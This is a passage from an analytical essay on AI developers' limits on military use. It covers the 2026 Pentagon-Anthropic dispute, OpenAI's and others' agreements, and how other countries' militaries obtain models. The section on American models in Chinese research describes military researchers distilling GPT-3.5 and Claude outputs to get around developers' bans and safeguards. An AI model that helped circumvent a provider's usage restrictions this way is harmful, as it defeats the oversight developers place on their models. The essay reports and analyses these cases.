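American antitrust law makes a formal agreement among developers risky, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia raised their fees. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it rejected the argument that public safety justified a ban on competitive bidding. A joint refusal to help with mass surveillance would differ from the lawyers' boycott in an important way, because it would not raise anyone's fees. But any company's lawyers would still worry about competitors jointly dictating terms to a customer.

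Thezvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed them. The Pentagon was talking to both, so it knew what each had conceded, while each developer had to guess what the other would do. The law, which is meant to protect customers from suppliers, gave a further advantage to the largest and most powerful customer in the market.

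Developers can adopt similar limits in ways that carry less antitrust risk. Each can announce its own limits without an agreement, and they can jointly ask Congress for a law, since antitrust law generally protects lobbying. The Department can also offer every developer the same limits, as OpenAI asked it to do. In March 2026 OpenAI said the Department planned a working group of leading developers, cloud providers and Department officials. The group might produce a common standard, although the Department would take part in the discussions.

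Joint refusal would be politically difficult even if the law allowed it. A single company that declines a contract can say the military is free to go elsewhere. If all the leading companies refused together, Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would become much more persuasive, and the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, as he had already threatened. Joint refusal also would not reduce q to zero, because the military can run open models without asking their developers, as the Army did with CamoGPT, though those models might be less capable.

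### February 2026 as a test

When Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors had "never raised" such concerns, he was in effect telling Anthropic that its competitors were likely to accept work it refused. His threats at the same meeting showed Anthropic the penalty it could face for refusing. His description of the other vendors was probably too simple. Five days earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had cited sources who said that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of the concerns. They may not have raised them with Hegseth. One of the sources said that people making PowerPoint slides are not developing autonomous weapons, so the executives had little reason to raise the concerns over office work on unclassified networks.

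OpenAI began negotiating its classified agreement the next day, a Wednesday, and signed it that Friday. Sam Altman said publicly the same Friday that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) described the safeguards OpenAI wanted and suggested they might meet the same resistance as Anthropic's. The Pentagon accepted a version of OpenAI's safeguards within hours of Anthropic's exclusion.

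The speed of the agreement has led many people to conclude that OpenAI undercut a competitor. Altman later admitted that it was "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept. OpenAI says that it wanted to calm the dispute, asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic, and opposed the supply-chain designation. Thezvi, who criticises the agreement, believes that Altman was sincere about this but thinks that signing so quickly weakened Anthropic's position. Altman could have been sincere and still had that effect, because a rival's motives make no difference to q, and the Pentagon had less reason to compromise once it had a replacement in sight.

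It is less clear that OpenAI supplied what Anthropic had refused. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had taken the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI says its agreement rules out both of the disputed uses. If so, the Pentagon replaced its supplier without obtaining those uses, and q for them stayed low. If critics are right that the agreement has loopholes, q was close to one. Which is right depends on contract terms that the government has largely kept secret.

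Google took longer. The Department announced Google's agreement for classified networks on 1 May, along with those of six other companies, and The Next Web reported that all seven had accepted terms that Anthropic would not. By then they had seen Anthropic penalised for refusing. None has said that the penalty influenced its decision, and some may never have objected to the terms.

With the illustrative numbers, a developer facing such willing rivals would have accepted. Anthropic refused, so its numbers must have been different. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which suggests a very high c. It may also have expected the courts to remove much of the penalty. But Anthropic's refusal does not confirm the formula, because almost any decision fits if the numbers are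 chosen afterwards. Changes over time would be a better test, for instance whether other developers ask for firmer limits if Anthropic wins its rehearing and the expected penalty falls.

Replacing Claude took the Department more than six months. A developer that refuses can therefore delay a military use even if a rival will eventually replace it. Delay might help a good deal against a harm that depends on urgency, such as rushing an unreliable weapon into a war, but it would help much less against a permanent surveillance programme.

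### Staff and customers

Employees protested at several companies. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 people working on AI at Google wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on Gemini. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) described two coalitions that also included workers at Amazon and Microsoft. One wanted those companies to refuse even when the contract belonged to a developer they had invested in.

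The open letter grew from about 225 signatures to nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Its 38 signatories argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks of AI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the Pentagon agreement, citing surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation.

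The 2026 protests had less effect than those at Google over Project Maven in 2018, and neither Google nor OpenAI withdrew. Fewer people protested, but refusing also put more at risk for the companies. Google lost one modest contract in 2018 and kept the Pentagon as a customer, whereas a company that refused in 2026 could expect to lose much more. Staff can raise c, but a government willing to raise p can offset this.

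Consumers also reacted quickly. On Saturday 28 February Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and by Monday it was the most popular across all phones, according to Sensor Tower data in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent that Saturday. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) suggested that OpenAI might have handed its biggest rival a victory, in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, according to *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (Axios, 2026).

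The most widely quoted figure comes from IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*, which reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent that Saturday, to roughly four times the usual number. The article compares the jump with a normal "daily churn" of 9 per cent. This is presumably the usual daily change in the number of uninstalls, since an app that lost 9 per cent of its users every day would lose more than 90 per cent of them in a month.

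These figures each cover a few days at most, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing for much of the year. Still, the backlash probably helped bring about a change to the agreement. On 2 March, three days after signing, OpenAI announced the extra wording on surveillance and bought data. OpenAI said it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible, and critics had also found real gaps in the first version. But the company obtained the firmer limit from the Pentagon in the same weekend that its staff and users were complaining loudest.

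Anthropic had more to gain from refusing than its rivals did. Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's valuation depends on its reputation as the safe alternative, and that the refusal was popular with technical staff, whom every developer is trying to recruit. If Anthropic had given in, customers might have doubted that reputation.

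According to the district court, Anthropic's business customers and investors raised concerns with the company. Its revenue kept growing, but that does not show that refusing helped. Businesses buy Claude mainly because it writes code and does other work well. A smaller company with a weaker product might not have survived the same penalty.

The penalty could also discourage companies from selling to the government, because a company with no military contracts has none to lose. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the business risk. Trade associations have an interest in giving that warning, and the agreements announced nine days after the brief suggest that the largest companies had decided the work was worth the risk. Smaller suppliers,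 which a single designation could put out of business, may decide otherwise.

### The case for working from inside

OpenAI defends its agreement mainly by arguing that a developer can make military AI safer by supplying it. The developer's engineers can explain what a model does badly, and its safety researchers can improve the safeguards as they learn. If the developer refuses, the military will use another developer's model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

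To add this to the formula, let g be the share of the harm that the developer's safeguards would prevent if it took the work, and suppose that a rival would have no such safeguards. The developer now refuses only when c + (1 − q − g)h > v + p. With the earlier numbers and g at one quarter, it refuses only if q is below one twelfth, instead of one third. If q and g add up to more than one, refusing leads to more harm than accepting, and a developer that cares about the harm has a reason to take the contract even if it earns nothing. The argument depends on the rival being less careful, and developers who each believe this about the others cannot all be right.

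Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. As a supplier, it obtained the March wording on bought data, which appears to restrict the Pentagon more than existing law does. It has also begun an initiative to help government watchdogs examine AI. OpenAI argues that oversight is almost impossible when small teams use "paper-era methods" to review systems working at machine speed. This is a real problem, and few people outside the developers have the expertise to help. But watchdogs that learn about AI from a supplier may also pick up the supplier's view of which risks matter.

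Anthropic's experience is the best evidence against the argument that serving the military helps a developer protect its limits and improve safety. Anthropic had served the military for longer than any other frontier developer, with a model built for the purpose, and by all accounts the customer was satisfied. This did not protect the company's two limits when the Pentagon decided to remove them. The company also could not see what the military was doing with Claude, so it had little chance to improve safety by observing its use.

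A supplier's influence also depends on its ability to leave. A developer that can leave without much harm to its business can insist that the military fix a dangerous practice as a condition of staying. If leaving brings a designation and a boycott, the military has less reason to listen, and the developer's engineers may raise fewer objections. The penalty that makes companies reluctant to refuse therefore also weakens the argument for working with the military to influence it from inside.

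OpenAI could strengthen its case by telling the congressional committees that oversee the military how often its filters blocked a request, how often the Department objected, and whether its staff had persuaded a command to change or abandon a use. The details would have to stay classified, but the committees could judge whether OpenAI's involvement had made any difference.

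## Other countries' militaries and their suppliers

Armed forces outside the United States want much the same tools, but the strongest models and the best-known military software for running them are American. If a European command depends on them, the supplier may object to a particular use, or the US government may order the supplier to stop supplying it. To avoid these risks, a government can pay a domestic developer or download an open-weight model.

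Where a model runs matters as much as who made it, so the table separates American services that run in the supplier's cloud from American software that runs on the customer's own network.

| Route | Example | Who controls updates | Who can cut off service | What limits the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American supplier's cloud | Israel and Microsoft | The supplier | The supplier, or Washington through it | Terms the supplier can enforce |
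| American software on the customer's network | NATO and Palantir | Palantir writes them and NATO approves them | Nobody immediately, according to Palantir, but support could end | The contract and NATO policy |
| Domestic developer | France and Mistral | Mistral trains new models and the ministry installs them | Mistral could withhold new versions | The contract and French law |
| Downloaded model | China's military and DeepSeek | The user or its contractor | Nobody, once the user has a copy | A licence that is very hard to enforce |

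### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Israel's use of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, is the clearest case of a supplier enforcing its terms against a foreign military. Azure also sells OpenAI's models, so the Israeli military could use them without a contract with OpenAI. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing internal company information, that the military's use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI tools in March 2024 was almost 200 times the level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. That figure does not measure how much the tools influenced the choice of targets. An Israeli intelligence officer told the agency that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

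On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a huge collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI services, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). According to AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), the review had found that the unit was using Microsoft's products to help conduct mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft did not name the AI services, so it is unclear whether they included OpenAI's models.

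Microsoft stored the unit's data in its own data centre, so it could do what Anthropic cannot do on an American classified network. Microsoft still learned of the surveillance from journalists. Smith wrote that the company's review used its own business records without opening the customer's files. A cloud supplier can see how much storage a customer buys and which services it runs, but may not know what the customer uses them for.

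Microsoft cut off the unit's access seven weeks after the Guardian's article, which gave the unit time to prepare. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reproduces the Guardian's account that the unit appeared to move the calls out of a Dutch data centre within days and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data before losing access. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the decision did not harm operations. Israeli officials were unlikely to admit serious damage, but having a copy of the data and another cloud company would explain why there was little.

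Microsoft therefore ended its own part in the surveillance, which probably continued anyway. Microsoft also took a smaller risk than Anthropic did, because Israel could switch to another supplier but could not impose anything like the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

### NATO's Maven

NATO chose American software that runs on the alliance's own systems. On 25 March 2025, its communications agency finalised the purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations (NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025)). NATO announced the purchase in April, during disputes with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine, and said the command would start using the software within 30 days (Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025)). Janes has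 since reported that the system is installed at SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters in Belgium, and at a subordinate command in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that NATO was still "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

NATO's Maven uses a French model as well as American ones. Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave, SHAPE's chief data officer, listed Mistral Small, from the French developer Mistral, and Meta's Llama as deployed (Gustave (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*). Both belong to families of downloadable models, so NATO can keep a copy even if its relations with either company break down. Neither is a frontier model by late 2026 standards.

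Gustave's examples suggest that this may not matter for some of the work. In one, software extracts people, places and equipment from raw intelligence reports and suggests how they are connected. Analysts use the results to model enemy forces for war games. In another, it cleans up readiness data from 32 countries that use different terms and formats, and staff then query the data in ordinary language. A modest model can probably do much of this, though if it missed a unit in the first task, the war game would misrepresent the enemy's forces.

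Palantir has told Europeans that neither it nor the US government can switch off NATO's Maven (Seyfferth, 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). That is plausible for software on a customer's own machines, but the software would still become less useful without the supplier's support. If Washington barred Palantir from supporting the system, the map would still work at first. Some months later, a member country might change the format of its radar data and nobody would fix the connection, or someone could find a security flaw that only Palantir could repair. The American appeals court saw the same problem in keeping an old version of Claude.

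The data can also stop while the software keeps running. In March 2025 the United States briefly paused sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. If a NATO headquarters lost a similar feed, its map software would still work but would show less information.

In Defence iQ's interview *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, says he wants suppliers with open designs because "we cannot afford proprietary silos". He also says that Maven is creating a de facto standard across the alliance and that NATO staff have already produced hundreds of "builders" on it. A shared system helps 32 militaries that cannot easily read one another's data. But NATO would have to rebuild each tool those builders make in Maven if it ever left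 Palantir, so it depends more on the company as it gets more use out of the system.

David also said that full security accreditation, then nearly complete, would let NATO add software without repeating the approval each time. This would speed up updates but remove a required review of changes by someone outside the project, so NATO would need to test new models separately.

A European replacement would not solve these problems. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the main obstacles to using such systems in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. A French or German program would still need permission to combine one country's secrets with another's.

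### Britain, France and Germany

Britain has accepted a good deal of dependence on American companies. In September 2025 its Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on military planning and targeting, which could lead to work worth up to £750 million over five years. The same month, Google announced a £400 million contract to provide the ministry with a cloud that can run without a connection to Google or the internet. The government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers possible uses of AI across the public sector, including defence and security, but it is a statement of intent and does not itself put a model on a military network. An isolated cloud protects Britain from a sudden cut-off, but Britain still needs the supplier for new versions.

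France has gone furthest towards a domestic supplier. It set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 to master the technology and "avoid dependence on other nations", in the words of Airbus (2025). In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral. According to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026), the armed forces and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the Navy's hydrographic office can use Mistral's models and software under AMIAD's supervision. The agreement lasts three years and includes work on assistants and tools for searching documents (Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*).

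According to Marchandon, Mistral said that its products would run on "France's own infrastructure" and that it would adapt its models to the ministry's needs. This gives France most of what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. The ministry keeps its prompts in-house, and Mistral cannot cut off its access remotely. If Mistral refused to supply a new version, the government would be dealing with a French firm under French law. The public announcements list no forbidden uses, so it is unclear whether Mistral kept limits like those that caused the American dispute.

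French work is also moving beyond documents. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics and embedded systems (computers built into equipment). In December 2025, France's procurement agency gave Airbus a contract worth up to €50 million to put AI into weapons, communications and other systems. The contract covers AI in general and may not involve a language model.

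France's independence is limited because Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips, which Washington could restrict. Mistral's models are also less capable than the best American ones. A ministry might reasonably accept a weaker model for reading secret reports if it controls that model. The choice is harder for cyber defence, where an attacker may be using the strongest model available.

Germany is using a mix of suppliers. Its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, were still not using Palantir's software in October 2026, according to Seyfferth, although a German officer posted to SHAPE may use it there. In May 2025 the Bundeswehr's IT company ordered an isolated cloud from Google. The closest German counterpart to the French agreement is a private partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a Munich company that makes drones and military software. The two companies announced it in February 2025 and planned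 models that combine images, language and action, so that a machine could interpret its surroundings and take spoken instructions.

By November 2026 several European defence ministries were looking for ways to limit their dependence on Palantir (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026), *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*). Officials acknowledged that no European company matched its size and operational experience (The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology (Oren (2026), *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Karp has an obvious interest in saying so, but giving up working software before a replacement exists would carry a military risk.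 Keeping Palantir's software while paying for an alternative to be developed costs more, but it would limit both that risk and long-term dependence.

### Ukraine's drones and its software

Image recognition accounts for much of the AI that people have in mind when they cite Ukraine as proof that AI already fights wars. A drone pilot marks a vehicle on a video screen, and when jamming cuts the radio link, software on the drone keeps comparing each new frame with the last and steers towards the same shape. The software runs on a small chip and doesn't need a language model.

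Ukraine also has decision software, including Delta, which CSET researchers list alongside Maven. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) also treats the war in Ukraine as a case of AI helping people decide, separately from weapons that act by themselves. A language model could summarise reports in such a system, but there is far less public evidence of this than of drones using computer vision. Ukraine's experience therefore provides a lot of evidence about how quickly an army can adopt AI in wartime, but very little about how reliable ChatGPT or Claude would be in combat.

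### What China's military has asked for

The best public evidence on China comes from notices inviting companies to bid for work from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger set, then read many of them and checked the translations against the Chinese. The requests included AI to predict unrest from news and social media, combine intelligence about targets, and control more than 80 aircraft at once.

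Later notices name particular language models. The table gives examples from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from a report by two US congressional committees, which IANS describes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | Models named | Purpose | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Use and local adaptation on a military office network | IANS |
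| March 2025 | DeepSeek "and other large models" | A cyber training range | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Laboratory research, using 16 Nvidia H100 chips | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing and flight path analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
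| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Writing software and building agents on a network without internet access | IANS |

Other requests sought DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". The Pentagon wants most of the same things, including translation, agents and several models to choose from, but the PLA acquires them differently. Because developers publish the weights, the PLA can name a model in a procurement notice and hire someone other than the developer to install it.

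Those installers are often small private firms. Cheung and Lau (2025) found in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that private companies had won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found a similar pattern in AI purchases generally, with close to three-quarters of the 338 contract winners coming from outside the traditional defence industry.

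### What the notices cannot show

A procurement notice is evidence that an office wanted something and had some money for it, but the office may never have received a working product. Reuters journalists reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records in 2025 but could not establish whether companies had built all the products, according to BusinessWorld. The congressional committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

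Analysts who count contract awards as delivered systems may count some that do not exist. Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person firm that had won one of the largest PLA contracts in Cheung and Lau's study, received a one-year ban from military procurement for falsified bidding documents (QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026)).

Some projects may also be counted twice. The committees cited a 10 July notice for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from the March 2025 notice. The two notices may cover different stages of one project. The total also depends on how people search. Reuters found about a dozen notices in 2025 that pointed to DeepSeek, while Cheung and Lau counted dozens within six months.

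Both numbers are tiny compared with the PLA's purchasing. Cheung and Lau estimate that the platform publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. DeepSeek could still be important, since most notices have nothing to do with software and the PLA can use a free model without a purchase order. The public notices also leave out classified projects, which probably include the most sensitive uses. Probasco and colleagues found mostly small budgets, deadlines of three to six months and no major weapons. These findings suggest that the PLA is running many experiments, at least in the work it makes public.

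### American models in Chinese research

Chinese military researchers have used American models in their work even though the models' developers refuse to sell to China. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a paper from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit. The unit's researchers wanted help with military source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and could then run that model entirely inside a military network.

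Researchers at a university close to the weapons industry used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for software that monitors social media. Anthropic says that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and watches for violations, and that a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, may lose the original's safeguards. Claude 3 Haiku is now long out of date, and published research is a poor guide to what the People's Liberation Army uses in operations. But a developer's ban gives limited protection against this method, because closing an account does not remove what a new model has already learned from the answers collected.

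Downloadable American models are even easier to adapt. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* described earlier examples, including ChatBIT, a military model that Chinese researchers built from Meta's Llama when Meta's terms forbade military use. Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and its suppliers had built intelligence tools on both foreign and Chinese models.

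### Whether Chinese developers can refuse

Taipei Times (2025) reported that a US State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The notices do not prove this, because a contractor can install DeepSeek's models without the company's help or knowledge. DeepSeek's licence for some earlier models banned military use "in any way", but the company released its R1 model in January 2025 under a standard open licence without that ban.

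The evidence about Zhipu is somewhat more direct. The congressional committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not describe the conversations. The visits alone do not show whether their purpose was sales, technical support or an attempt to apply pressure.

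Chinese law makes it hard for a company to refuse the military publicly. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. It does not require every developer to build whatever the PLA orders. A company could perhaps decline a contract quietly or plead that it lacks the staff, but it could not expect a ruling like Judge Lin's. No Chinese developer is known to have fought its military in public as Anthropic did. This is weak evidence that they all agree with the PLA's plans, since a company that objected would have good reason to keep quiet.

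Once a developer has published a model's weights, refusing to supply a military would achieve little, because anyone can download the model, including the PLA and its opponents. The developer could still withhold its next model or its engineers' help, and Beijing could also withhold models from foreigners. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee reported that China had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A military that builds on downloaded Chinese models can keep its copies but, like NATO with Palantir, cannot count on getting the next version.

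### Whether rivals will hold back

American officials and companies often argue that limits on military AI are pointless because China will not accept any. The notices support part of that argument well. They show that the PLA wants language models for intelligence, command and cyber attack, and that American companies' reluctance has not stopped it from looking for them.

There is much weaker evidence that China would let a model choose targets or order an attack without a person deciding. The PLA's newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders, though official newspapers publish what suits their owners. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can hold to this position. Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees AI as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which is a reason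 to delegate more to AI.

Chinese military researchers have raised the same objections as American ones. In the papers that Cheung and Lau reviewed, some complained of unstable results, small tests and "black-box" decisions, and warned that one DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Caution served their own military's interests, because a commander gains nothing from a system that wastes missiles or starts a fight the leadership did not want. This caution does not depend on sharing American values, but it may weaken as the models improve.

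The strongest evidence that rivals will press ahead comes from cyber operations. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest downloadable model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also concluded that Chinese systems can contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. If an American developer withheld such a tool from the US military's network defenders, they would be worse off against attackers who could download one.

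The argument applies to only some of the uses that Anthropic refused. If China built a weapon that reacted faster than any human could, American commanders would have to respond somehow, perhaps with a similar weapon. But China's surveillance of its own citizens gives the Pentagon no military reason to analyse the movements of Americans.
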